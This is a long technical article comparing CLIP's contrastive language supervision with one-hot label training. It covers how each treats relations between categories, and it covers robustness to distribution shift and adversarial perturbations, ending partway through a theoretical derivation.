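# Language Supervision and One-Hot Labels: How CLIP Represents Related Categories and Whether It Is More Robust

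## One-hot labels, captions and two kinds of robustness

An image classifier assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list. It is usually a neural network trained on example images that each have a single category label. CLIP, a model OpenAI published in 2021, learned instead from images paired with text from the internet. The two kinds of training give a model different information about related categories. Experiments are needed to determine whether that difference also makes a model more reliable on unfamiliar kinds of images or on images that someone has deliberately altered.

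### One-hot targets and cross-entropy

A classifier might have three categories: husky, malamute and lorry. The network turns a photograph into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and its last layer computes one score per category from that list. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For a photograph of a husky, the output might be 0.70 for husky, 0.29 for malamute and 0.01 for lorry.

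Training needs a target to compare this output with. The one-hot target for the photograph is (1, 0, 0): the correct category has the value 1 and every other category has 0. Training then adjusts the network so as to lower the cross-entropy between the target t and the predicted probabilities p:

L = −Σₖ tₖ log pₖ

With a one-hot target, every term but one vanishes, and the loss is −log p(husky), here −log 0.70, or about 0.36. The loss would be the same if the network had assigned 0.70 to husky, 0.01 to malamute and 0.29 to lorry, although most people would find this answer stranger, since a malamute is another sled dog and a lorry is not a dog.

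A soft target spreads some of the value over other categories. With the target (0.80, 0.19, 0.01), the loss is about 0.57 for the answer that leans towards malamute and 1.17 for the answer that leans towards lorry. A soft target needs a source for its numbers, such as human judgements, a tree of categories or text.

### From word vectors to CLIP

Most of the research uses ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 categories and about 1.28 million training images. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) explains that ImageNet's makers built it on the structure of WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. ImageNet therefore comes with a record of which categories are related, but ordinary one-hot training doesn't use it.

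In *DeViSE* (2013), Frome, Corrado and colleagues objected that standard classifiers "treat all labels as disconnected and unrelated", and tried to use language to capture the relations between labels. They first trained a language model on 5.4 billion words of Wikipedia, which gave similar vectors to terms that occur in similar contexts. They then took a network already trained on ImageNet, removed its softmax layer and retrained it so that its output for an image was closer to the correct label's vector than to any other label's, by a fixed margin.

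DeViSE's most accurate version classified 54.9% of test images correctly, slightly below the softmax classifier's 55.6%. But DeViSE's errors were more sensible. Among each model's top 20 guesses, the share that fell near the true category in ImageNet's hierarchy was 0.341 for the DeViSE version that did better on this measure and 0.319 for the softmax classifier. When the researchers replaced the word vectors with random ones of the same length, the share fell to 0.248, so the gain came from the structure of the language rather than from using vectors as such.

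Other groups have trained image models directly on accompanying text since at least 1999, when Mori and colleagues trained a model to predict the nouns and adjectives in documents paired with images. These systems stayed small or inaccurate. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which applied a simplified form of one of them, ConVIRT, to 400 million image-text pairs. CLIP uses a contrastive loss to train an image encoder and a text encoder so that an image's embedding is more similar to that of its own caption than to those of the other captions in the batch.

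CLIP can act as a zero-shot classifier, which needs no labelled images of the task, by embedding the category names as text and picking the one nearest to the image. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the frozen embeddings, using labelled images, to test what the embeddings contain. The best zero-shot CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet, matching the original ResNet-50, a widely used network trained on all 1.28 million labelled images. A zero-shot system from 2017 reached 11.5%, though Radford and colleagues caution that CLIP probably used more than a thousand times as much computation in training.

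### The conjecture

The conjecture is that one-hot labels discard the relations between categories, that language restores them, and that models that learn from language should therefore be harder to fool. Each of these three claims can be false even if the other two are true.

One-hot labels discard the relations between categories. *Improving Model Training via Self-learned Label Representations* (2022) gives the example of sandal, sneaker and shirt, where the encoding loses the fact that two of the three are footwear. A network trained on such labels may still learn these relations from the data. Huskies and malamutes look alike, so a network that has seen many of both may well place them close together, even if it was trained on one-hot labels. The paper's method depends on the network learning such relations, because it derives new label representations from the training data as the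 classifier learns.

Whether language restores the relations between categories depends on what people write. For *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. One photograph labeled "drake" had the title "Reflected Duck" and tags that included "lake", "water" and "bird". These words connect drakes to other birds, which a category number cannot do. A photograph of a rocking chair had the title "SILENT ROCKER" and a description that began with a remark about somebody's mother having left the building. About 94% of the texts contained the name of the category, so most were relevant, but texts can be relevant without systematically describing which categories resemble each other.

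The claim that representing relations between categories improves robustness is the least secure step in the argument. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Categorical Label Representations for Image Classification*, trained classifiers to output large, complex patterns instead of category probabilities, and found that the resulting features withstood several attacks better at comparable accuracy. But their patterns included audio spectrograms, shuffled spectrograms and random matrices, and a random matrix contains no information about whether a husky resembles a malamute. If such targets help, the benefit comes from something other than category relations. *Beyond One-Hot-Encoding* (2023) did add semantic information to one-hot labels, but left resistance to attacks for further research.

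"Harder to fool" also covers two different properties, which researchers measure with different tests. The first is robustness to distribution shift, where the test images differ in kind from the training images. For example, a classifier may fail on a charcoal drawing of a husky because it was trained only on photographs. The second is robustness to deliberate attack, where an attacker computes a tiny change to the pixels of an ordinary photograph of a husky that can make the classifier label it "lorry".

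### ImageNet and its shifted versions

Five test sets recur in work on distribution shift. Each uses all or some of ImageNet's categories but with different images.

- ImageNet-V2 is a set of 10,000 new photographs for which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the original collection procedure as closely as they could; models still lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy.
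- ImageNet-Sketch, from Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, has 50,000 black-and-white sketches, 50 for each of the 1,000 categories.
- ImageNet-R, from Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, has 30,000 renditions of 200 categories, such as paintings, embroidery and toys, which the instructions for the original ImageNet had told annotators to leave out.
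- ImageNet-A, from Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, has 7,500 photographs in 200 categories, chosen because ResNet-50 gets them wrong.
- ObjectNet, from Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, in *ObjectNet*, shows objects against random backgrounds and from random angles, and 113 of its categories overlap with ImageNet's.

ImageNet-A is an unusually hard test of distribution shift. Its name can be confusing because the "A" stands for "adversarial", but the dataset's makers searched for difficult pictures and did not alter any. To collect dragonflies, they downloaded 81,413 images, discarded those that ResNet-50 could classify, which left 8,925, and picked 80 by hand after further filtering. They estimate that people classify about 90% of the finished dataset correctly.

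### Effective robustness

Accuracy on sketches is a poor measure of robustness by itself, because a classifier that does better on ordinary photographs usually does better on sketches too. On ImageNet-V2 the relation is close to a straight line: Recht and colleagues found that a model's new accuracy was about 1.11 times its old accuracy, minus 20.2 points. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, turned this regularity into a measure. They fitted a trend b to 78 ordinary ImageNet models, meaning models trained on the standard training set without any special technique for robustness. The effective robustness of a model f is its distance above that trend:

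acc_shifted(f) − b(acc_ImageNet(f))

They fit the line after converting each accuracy a to log(a / (1 − a)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. If the shifted test set covers only some ImageNet categories, they compute the ImageNet accuracy on just those categories.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trend predicts 40% accuracy on sketches for a model that scores 70% on ImageNet, and 52% for a model that scores 80%. Model A scores 70% on ImageNet and 50% on sketches, so its effective robustness is 50 − 40 = 10 points. Model B scores 80% and 53%, so its effective robustness is 1 point. B recognises more sketches than A, but only slightly more than its ImageNet accuracy predicts. On the real test sets, zero-shot CLIP lies well above the trend.

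Effective robustness can be misleading when a method lowers accuracy. Taori and colleagues tested models on neighbouring frames of a video, counting the worst frame. On one of these tests, models trained on attacked images (adversarial training) showed 6.7 points of effective robustness on average, but the ResNet-50 versions classified 8.5 points fewer of the frames correctly than the same network without that training. A model can rise above the trend while losing accuracy on both the ordinary images and the test frames, if its accuracy falls faster on the ordinary images. A single trend line also does not fit results on ImageNet-A. Its images were selected using ResNet-50, so weaker models score near chance and stronger ones improve steeply.

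### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered on purpose, often imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies it. The attacker looks for a change δ to the image x that raises the model's loss as far as possible while no pixel value moves by more than a perturbation budget ε:

maximise L(x + δ) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

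Image files usually store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so researchers write the budget as a fraction of 255. A budget of 8/255 allows each value to change by up to 8. A common attack, projected gradient descent, computes which direction of change raises the loss, takes a small step in that direction, trims any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. A high value may mean that the model is robust or that the attack is weak, since a stronger attack at the same budget could lower it.

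Attack budgets vary between papers. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) treats 8/255 as standard for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten categories. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) uses 0.5/255, a sixteenth of that, because models without adversarial training are so easy to attack. Comparing one model's robust accuracy at 8/255 with another's at 0.5/255 gives almost no evidence of which model is better.

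Models that resist adversarial attacks do not reliably do better on unfamiliar images. Hendrycks and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a higher error rate on ImageNet-R than an ordinary one (68.6% versus 63.9%). Across 204 models, Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial changes, including attacks, was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural shifts. A model's performance on sketches is therefore not evidence of its robustness to attacks, or vice versa.

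Attacks matter even where no attacker is likely. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* argues that they reveal how poorly people understand the systems they build. In its view, developers may believe that a network has learned to recognise birds when it has learned a stranger set of images that happens to include birds.

### What each kind of study can establish

CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet classifier in many ways, so comparing released models on shifted test sets or under attack can show which is more robust and by how much, but not why. Fang and colleagues list five possible causes of CLIP's robustness to shift: the size of the training set, the kinds of images in it, language during training, language in the prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss.

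Training on the same images with different supervision rules out most of these rival explanations. The Flickr texts make this possible for ImageNet because they give each photograph a caption as well as a label. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) takes the same approach with CLIP and DINO, a method that learns from images without text. However, the half a million captioned photographs are only a little over a thousandth of CLIP's training set, so training on them would not reveal an effect of language that needs far more data.

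Experiments that change only the training targets come closest to testing whether relations between categories affect robustness. For example, *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals* (2022) compares models trained on soft labels with models trained on one-hot labels, using test images increasingly unlike the training images. Without a control like the random vectors in DeViSE, such a study can't show whether a benefit comes from the relations or just from having a richer target. A benefit from soft labels also may not extend to captions.

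Another approach measures how closely a trained model's errors or embeddings follow a category tree, and checks across many models whether this correlates with accuracy under distribution shift. A correlation would be consistent with the conjecture, but better training data could produce both the closer match to the tree and the higher accuracy. Mathematical arguments can instead prove that captions help under stated assumptions, but they leave open whether real captions meet those assumptions.

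Fine-tuning studies train an existing CLIP model further, with class labels or with text. They provide evidence about which training target preserves robustness, but only indirect evidence about where the robustness came from. Adversarial training with text is a special case. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) uses captions instead of class labels to guide the attacks on which the model trains. Higher robust accuracy there would mean that captions improve a defence, which is a much narrower claim than saying that learning from captions protects a model by itself.

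## How each training objective treats relations between categories

Training changes a classifier's scores through the gradient of the loss, which gives the size and direction of the push on each score. For softmax followed by cross-entropy the gradient is simple. Let zₖ be the score of category k, so that log pₖ = zₖ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). For any target t whose values add up to 1, the loss is then

L = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − Σₖ tₖ zₖ

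and its derivative with respect to one score is

∂L/∂zₖ = pₖ − tₖ

Training changes each score in proportion to tₖ − pₖ, the target minus the prediction. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) treats this difference as a force that pulls the prediction towards the target.

For the husky photograph, the one-hot target over husky, malamute and lorry is (1, 0, 0), and the soft target is (0.80, 0.18, 0.02).

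| Output | One-hot loss | One-hot push on the scores | Soft loss | Soft push on the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.35, 0.05) | 0.51 | +0.40, −0.35, −0.05 | 0.66 | +0.20, −0.17, −0.03 |
| (0.60, 0.05, 0.35) | 0.51 | +0.40, −0.05, −0.35 | 0.97 | +0.20, +0.13, −0.33 |

The one-hot loss doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong categories. Its gradient doesn't reflect relations between categories either, since how strongly training lowers a wrong category's score depends only on that category's current probability. With the soft target, training instead raises the score for malamute in the second output. But not every soft target encodes relations. Label smoothing moves a little of the target value evenly to all categories, so it adds no information about which ones are related.

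The gradient is zero only when p equals t. With a one-hot target, the correct class would need a probability of exactly 1, which softmax approaches only as the gaps between its score and the others grow without limit. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss long after the network classifies every training image correctly.

### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied this late stage. They trained three types of network on seven datasets, including ImageNet, with equal numbers of images per category, and continued for 300 or 350 passes through the data. The embeddings of each category's training images drew together around their mean. Once the researchers had subtracted the average of all the embeddings, the category means approached equal lengths and equal angles to each other, with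 a cosine for every pair of

cos = −1 / (K − 1)

where K is the number of categories. They named the whole pattern neural collapse.

This is the widest angle that can separate every pair of K categories equally. With three categories, its cosine is −1/2, so husky, malamute and lorry form an equilateral triangle. With ImageNet's 1,000 categories, the cosine is about −0.001, almost a right angle. The weight vectors of the last layer settle into the same arrangement. At the limit, the model is no more likely to mistake a husky for a malamute than for a lorry.

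Papyan and colleagues also found that the networks became more robust to adversarial examples as the collapse progressed. This is weak evidence against the conjecture that representing relations protects a model, since the category means were losing their relations as robustness improved. The evidence is weak because the training loss was also falling throughout, which could explain the improvement.

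### Similarities learned from the pixels

Mathematical accounts of neural collapse usually ignore the pixels and treat each image's embedding as a free variable. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested what real networks retain. They merged the ten categories of CIFAR-10 into five arbitrary pairs, such as airplane with dog and cat with ship, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels. The embeddings collapsed into five clusters, as expected, but each cluster still consisted of two smaller ones. The researchers separated these with a clustering algorithm that had no access to the original labels, then trained a linear classifier on the resulting clusters. The classifier reached over 93% accuracy on the original ten-category test set, about the same as the network achieves when trained on all ten labels. The smaller clusters remained after 1,000 passes through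 the data.

That experiment shows that a network can keep differences that its labels leave out. Images of huskies and malamutes present the opposite problem, since they look similar but have different labels. In Ren's experiments with handwritten digits, which are closer to this case, one training step on an image of a 4 also raised the probability of "4" for an image of a 9, but had almost no effect on an image of a 0. These effects built up during training and faded as the network approached convergence.

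Ren also used an artificial dataset with three categories and known true probabilities. The network's predictions for hard examples moved first towards those probabilities and later towards the one-hot label. Early in training, a hard example's prediction is influenced most by similar examples with other labels. Once the network fits those examples well, their p − t shrinks and the hard example's own label becomes the main influence. A classifier may therefore represent graded similarity better halfway through training than at the end.

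Knowledge distillation uses the similarities between categories that remain in a trained classifier's output probabilities. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a small network on the output probabilities of a large one. They observed that a classifier may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but one still many times greater than its probability of being a carrot. To give such small probabilities more influence on training, they divided the scores by a temperature T above 1 before the softmax, which flattens the distribution.

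On handwritten digits, the large network made 67 test errors. The small network made 146 when trained with ordinary labels and 74 when it also had to match the large network's softened outputs. In another run, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the images used for distillation. The small network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after the researchers corrected its bias against that answer. It had learned about 3s only from the probabilities that the large network assigned to "3" on images of other digits.

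The relations a classifier learns this way need not match the dictionary meanings of its labels. Hinton and colleagues grouped the categories that a Google model with 15,000 labels tended to predict together. One group contained bridge, suspension bridge and viaduct, but also chimney. Another contained Easter, bridal showers and tea parties, which presumably look alike in photographs.

### CLIP's training step

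CLIP has no fixed list of categories. Each training step uses a batch of N images with their N captions, and proceeds as follows.

1. The image encoder, a ResNet or a vision transformer, computes an embedding for each image. The text encoder, also a transformer, computes one for each caption.
2. A linear layer on each side maps the embeddings into a common space. CLIP then scales them to length 1, so that the dot product of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them.
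3. CLIP computes the cosine of every image with every caption, which gives a table of N rows and N columns. The matching pairs lie on the diagonal.
4. It multiplies all the cosines by a scale s, which is 1 divided by the temperature.
5. It applies softmax and cross-entropy to each row, with the image's own caption as the correct answer, and to each column, with the caption's own image as the correct answer. The loss is the average of the two directions.

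With uᵢ for the embedding of image i and vᵢ for that of its caption, the loss is

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(s uᵢ·vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(s uᵢ·vⱼ) ) + log( exp(s uᵢ·vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(s uⱼ·vᵢ) ) ]

Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so the table holds about 1.07 billion cosines. The scale is necessary because cosines only range from −1 to 1. Without it, CLIP would give an image's own caption a probability of only about 0.0002, even if their cosine were 1 and the image's cosine with every other caption were −1. CLIP learns the scale during training, starting from about 14 (a temperature of 0.07). Radford and colleagues capped it at 100 because training became unstable above that.

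Suppose a photograph of a husky has cosines of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.15 with the captions "a husky", "a malamute" and "a lorry" (these numbers are invented). At a scale of 100 the scores are 30, 28 and 15, and softmax gives probabilities of about 0.88, 0.12 and almost 0. At the starting scale the same cosines give 0.54, 0.40 and 0.06. Even the right caption has a low cosine because images and texts tend to occupy separate regions of the common space. In *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2025) found that a flat boundary perfectly separated the two kinds of embedding in all eight models they tested, which came from a family closely related to CLIP.

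The target for this row is (1, 0, 0), as in the classifier. *Harmony* (2024) gives the target for the whole batch as an identity matrix, with 1 for each image paired with its own caption and 0 for every other pair. The gradient is again p − t, so training pushes the husky caption's score up by 0.12, the malamute caption's down by 0.12, and the lorry caption's hardly at all. Training therefore pushes hardest against the wrong captions closest to the image, which will often be the related ones.

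The standard loss still uses one positive pair per sample and treats the rest of the batch as negatives (*What Makes Synthetic Hard Negatives Work in Vision-Language Pretraining?*, 2026). Radford and colleagues compare each training step to a classification dataset with 32,768 categories and one example of each.

### Building a zero-shot classifier

When CLIP acts as a zero-shot classifier, the embeddings of texts such as "A photo of a husky" are the weight vectors of its last layer. CLIP multiplies the image's cosine with each of them by the scale and applies softmax. With the three texts in the example as categories, it gives "husky" a probability of 0.88. Radford and colleagues point out that this is an ordinary linear classifier whose inputs and weights all have length 1. An ImageNet classifier learns a separate weight vector for each category from labelled images, whereas CLIP's text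 encoder computes the vectors from words.

The wording therefore affects accuracy. Adding "A photo of a" before the category name improved accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points, since few captions on the internet consist of a single word. Averaging the embeddings of 80 phrasings added another 3.5 points. Words can also introduce false relations that category numbers do not, because one word can have unrelated meanings. ImageNet has separate categories for the machine and the bird called "crane", and "boxer" can mean a dog or an athlete.

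### False negatives in the batch

If the malamute caption were replaced with "a sled dog resting", taken from someone else's photograph, the new caption would describe the husky correctly but its target would still be 0, making it a false negative. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) calls the assumption that other images' texts are unrelated "usually noisy and imperfect".

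Gao, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining*, worked out the consequences. Suppose that m captions in the batch fit an image, and let q be the target that assigns 1/m to each of them. The push on the scores then splits into two parts:

t − p = (q − p) + (t − q)

The first part teaches the model which captions are true of the image, and disappears once the model has learned this. The second part depends only on the batch, so training never removes it. In the example, two captions fit the image and t − q is (0.5, −0.5, 0), which constantly pushes the model to score "a husky" above "a sled dog resting".

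If m captions fit an image, a model that scores them equally can give the paired one a probability of at most 1/m, so its loss on that image can't fall below log m, which is 0.69 when m is 2. To get a lower loss, the model has to use something other than the captions' meaning, such as their phrasing or an incidental mark in the image.

Gao and colleagues saw this happen with chest X-rays, where many reports share the same findings and "cardiomegaly" and "enlarged heart" count as different answers. A model trained on full reports reached a classification score of 66.1, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, then declined to 60.1 while its training loss continued to fall. One model's accuracy at locating enlarged hearts dropped from 0.394 in its best version to 0.213 in its final version, as its attention shifted to markers and medical devices. With batches of 1,024, the models learned almost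 nothing. The same failures appeared on artificial images of cubes, spheres and cylinders with similarly overlapping descriptions, so the failures do not require medical images or vocabulary.

How far this applies to CLIP depends on how often internet captions overlap, which researchers disagree about. Gao and colleagues assume overlap is rare, which would make m close to 1 and the second part of the push close to 0. *Data Efficient Language-supervised Zero-shot Recognition with Optimal Transport Distillation* (2021) considers it common for an image to match another image's caption better than its own. *FFF* (2024) adds that web datasets contain duplicates and near-duplicates, which several groups have handled by softening the targets.

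False negatives probably distort CLIP's training far less than they distort training on X-ray reports. CLIP's dataset contains 400 million pairs, with at most 20,000 collected for each of 500,000 search terms. A term at that limit supplies roughly 1.6 pairs to an average batch. A caption as specific as "a husky" should therefore seldom fit another image in its batch, though a general one such as "a dog outdoors" will fit images found through many other terms.

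### How relations enter through the text

The contrastive loss does not require malamutes to lie near huskies. If the embeddings had more dimensions than there were pairs, the loss would be lowest with all the pairs at equal angles, as in neural collapse. Real models have far fewer dimensions than pairs. Bangachev and colleagues cite one with about a thousand dimensions and ten billion pairs. They show that when the model also learns its scale, many arrangements can bring the loss to zero. Each image only has to be closer to its own caption than to any other by some margin, so the malamute caption may be the second closest to a husky image or the furthest from it.

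The relations come instead from the text encoder, which computes the embeddings of both husky and malamute captions. If captions for both breeds often contain "dog", "sled" and "snow", a training step on a husky caption also changes the embeddings of malamute captions, much as learning a 4 affected the 9 in Ren's experiment. CLIP's text encoder starts from random values, so it has to learn which words are related from the captions and their images, whereas DeViSE inherited similarities from an encyclopedia.

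Captions shape the image embeddings. *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (Santurkar, Dubois et al., 2022) explains that contrastive training teaches a model to treat an image and its positive partner as equivalent. When the partner is a cropped or recoloured copy of the image, the model learns to ignore cropping and colour. When the partner is a caption, training moves the embeddings of photographs with similar captions closer together, even if their pixels are very different. A caption that names several things, such as a husky, a child and a sled, connects the photograph to all of them, while a one-hot label connects it to only one.

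To test two of these features of captions, Santurkar and colleagues trained CLIP models on COCO, a set of about 120,000 everyday photographs, using artificial captions built from its object labels. When the captions named every object and always used the same word for the same object, linear probes on the models averaged 59.2% accuracy on other datasets. Accuracy fell to 57.7% when the captions left objects out, and to 56.6% when they also used varying words for the same object.

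Naming more things therefore helped a little. Using different words for the same thing hurt performance, although synonyms are one way language might connect categories. A model trained on a dataset of this size apparently has trouble learning that two words mean the same thing. Giving each image several captions removed most of this loss, and the scores were then 58.9% with varying words and 59.3% with consistent ones. All these figures measure how useful the embeddings are for new tasks, not robustness.

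### Captions that contain only a category name

Researchers can also turn a labelled dataset into captions by writing "a photo of a [class]" for every image. This removes almost everything described above. The words around the class name are the same in every caption, so they can't distinguish or connect categories, and no caption mentions snow or a sled.

The loss itself becomes that of a one-hot classifier. Take a batch with two huskies, one malamute and one lorry. The two husky captions are identical, so they have the same embedding and the same score. With the earlier cosines and a scale of 100, each has a probability of about 0.47 for a husky photograph, which makes 0.94 for huskies together. In general, if m images in the batch share a category and P is the total probability of that category, then

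−log(P / m) = −log P + log m

The first term, here 0.07, is the usual classification loss. The second, here 0.69, is a constant and doesn't affect the gradient. The false negative is harmless here because the two husky captions have the same embedding, so the upward push on one and the downward push on the other combine to give the ordinary push of 1 − P. In the other direction, from captions to images, the targets of the two identical captions average to one half for each husky photograph. This trains all husky photographs to match the text equally well, and again provides no information about malamutes.

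The only language left in these captions is the wording of the names. The text encoder can use the word that "Norfolk terrier" and "Norwich terrier" share, but "husky" and "malamute" have no word in common. Any further similarity has to come from the pixels, as it does in a classifier. An experiment with these captions therefore tests the contrastive loss and the two encoders, with very little language involved.

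Some methods, such as UniCL, train on both captioned and labelled images. UniCL treats the two alike except for the number of positive pairs, according to *Prefix Conditioning Unifies Language and Label Supervision* (2022).

### The sigmoid loss

Zhai and colleagues replaced the softmax in SigLIP, a successor to CLIP from Google. SigLIP makes a separate yes-or-no decision about every pair of image and caption. With y = +1 for a matching pair and −1 for any other, the loss for one pair is

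log(1 + exp(−y (s u·v + b)))

The model learns the bias b along with the scale s. Since nearly all pairs in a batch are mismatches, training starts with s = 10 and b = −10, which gives a pair with a cosine of 0.30 a probability of about 0.001 for "yes".

Under softmax, the probabilities of all the captions must sum to 1, whereas a sigmoid model can assign a high probability to both "a husky" and "a sled dog resting". The training labels don't encourage this, because they still mark only the original caption as a match. When Gao and colleagues repeated their X-ray experiments with a sigmoid loss, they saw the same decline and the same failure with large batches.

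The sigmoid loss needs less memory than softmax, and Zhai and colleagues found it clearly more accurate at batch sizes below about 16,000, with little difference above that. Softmax compares captions for one image at a time, while a perfect score under the sigmoid loss requires a single threshold that separates all matching pairs from all others. A malamute caption paired with a husky photograph must score below that threshold, but it may score just below it or as low as a lorry caption.

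## A mathematical argument that captions help under distribution shift

*Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, learning from captions makes a model more accurate under distribution shift. The paper compares a simplified form of CLIP's training with supervised training on one-hot labels. The argument is about spurious features, which accompany a category in the training data but not in general. If nearly all training photographs of cows show grass, a model may learn to identify cows by the grass and then fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

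### The simplified setting

In the theory, an image and its caption both come from the same short list of numbers z, the underlying features. The first example has two features and two categories, which could be cows (y = 1) and camels (y = −1). The core feature z₁ describes the animal and varies around y with standard deviation σ₁, because cows differ in shape and colour. The spurious feature z₂ describes the ground and varies around a with standard deviation σ₂, where a is 1 for grass and −1 for sand.

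In the training data, a equals y with probability p close to 1, so nearly all cows stand on grass and nearly all camels on sand. In the test data, which represent the real world, the ground is independent of the animal.

An image is the features multiplied by a matrix that spreads them over many pixels, plus random noise. A caption is the same features multiplied by a different matrix, plus its own noise. In this initial setup, captions therefore mention everything in the picture.

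Both encoders are linear: one multiplies an image by a matrix W_I, the other multiplies a text by a matrix W_T. The similarity sᵢⱼ of image i and caption j is the dot product of their embeddings. Xue and colleagues used a linearised contrastive loss from Nakada, Gulluk and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Multimodal Contrastive Learning and Incorporating Unpaired Data*:

L = (average sᵢⱼ of mismatched pairs) − (average sᵢᵢ of matching pairs) + (ρ/2)‖W_Iᵀ W_T‖²

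The last term, with a constant ρ above 0, keeps the weights from growing without limit. Because there is no softmax, training pushes equally against every wrong caption, whereas CLIP pushes hardest against the ones closest to the image.

The model classifies an image by comparing it with one prompt per category. The cow prompt represents the average cow in the test data as text. Those cows stand on grass and sand equally often, so the cow prompt is (1, 0), and the camel prompt is (−1, 0).

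### Similarity as a sum of covariances

Write G for the product W_Iᵀ W_T, so that an image x and a text x′ have the similarity xᵀGx′. Let S be the average of the product x x′ᵀ over matching pairs minus its average over mismatched pairs. The loss then becomes

L = −Σ Sᵢⱼ Gᵢⱼ + (ρ/2) Σ Gᵢⱼ²

Each entry of G has its own quadratic, which is lowest at Gᵢⱼ = Sᵢⱼ/ρ. If the embeddings have enough dimensions, training therefore copies S into the encoders. With enough data the noise averages out, and what remains of S is the cross-covariance C of the features. Its entry Cᵢⱼ measures how strongly feature i in the images varies together with feature j in their captions. Apart from the constant 1/ρ, which doesn't affect which prompt wins, an image with features z and a text with features z′ have a similarity of approximately

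Σᵢ Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ zᵢ z′ⱼ

This lemma reduces the whole of training to a small table. For the cows and camels it is:

| | Animal in the caption | Ground in the caption |
|---|---|---|
| Animal in the image | 1 + σ₁² | 2p − 1 |
| Ground in the image | 2p − 1 | 1 + σ₂² |

The 1 in the entry 1 + σ₁² comes from the difference between cows and camels, and the σ₁² comes from the differences among cows and among camels.

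### Intra-class contrasting: the cow and the grass

Suppose σ₁ is 1, σ₂ is close to 0 and p is close to 1. The four entries are then 2, 1, 1 and 1, and an image's similarity to the cow prompt is 2z₁ + z₂. Its similarity to the camel prompt is the negative of this. A typical cow on sand has the features (1, −1) and scores 2 − 1 = 1, so the model classifies it as a cow. An odd-looking cow on sand, with z₁ = 0.3, scores 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so the model classifies it as a camel.

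The animal counts twice as much as the ground because cows vary in appearance and grass doesn't. In training, a photograph of a brown cow on grass has to match its own caption better than it matches "a spotted cow on grass" from another photograph. Both captions mention grass, so only the cow can distinguish them, and training strengthens the connection between a cow's appearance and its description. Xue and colleagues call this intra-class contrasting.

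The argument for supervised learning relies on a 2020 theorem by Sagawa and colleagues. If training continues long enough, a linear classifier approaches the solution that separates all the training images with the smallest possible weights. When σ₁ is 1, about 16% of cows have a negative z₁. A classifier that relies on the animal has to memorise all of these cows from the noise in their pixels. One that relies on the grass has to memorise only the few cows on sand, so it needs smaller weights.

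Under the theorem, supervised learning reaches at most 2/3 accuracy on the test data, and at most 1/3 on animals that stand on the unexpected ground. The caption-trained model reaches at least 81% on the test data and at least 69% on those animals. The table below gives the percentages for σ₁ = 1, with σ₂ at its limit of 0 and p at its limit of 1. The supervised learning figures assume that the weight on the ground is 1.51 times the weight on the animal, the smallest ratio the proof allows.

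| Classifier | Weights (animal : ground) | Expected ground | Unexpected ground | All test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | 1 : 1.51 | 99% | 31% | 65% |
| Detailed captions | 2 : 1 | 93% | 69% | 81% |
| Best possible | 1 : 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% |

Supervised learning is 6 points more accurate on images like those in training, almost all of which show the expected ground, but the caption-trained model is 38 points more accurate on images with the unexpected ground. The caption-trained model therefore has higher accuracy under shift as well as higher effective robustness.

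### Inter-class feature sharing: the leafless tree

Photographs labelled "tree" mostly show green leaves, so they do little to teach a supervised classifier to separate trees from the colour green. Photographs of wolves or ski resorts may have bare trees in the background, but their labels are only "wolf" and "ski resort". If the captions mention the trees, a contrastive model can learn from these pictures that trees aren't always green.

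The second example formalises this idea with 2m categories in m pairs. Each pair has a core feature, which is 1 for one category and −1 for the other, and a spurious feature of strength α. The spurious feature always has the same sign as the core feature in the training data, but its sign is random in the test data. Every image also contains the core and spurious features of the other pairs, with random signs and scaled by a factor β below 1.

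When the model compares an image with a prompt, C gives these weights to the core feature and its spurious companion:

core: (1 + (m − 1)β²) / m

spurious: α / m

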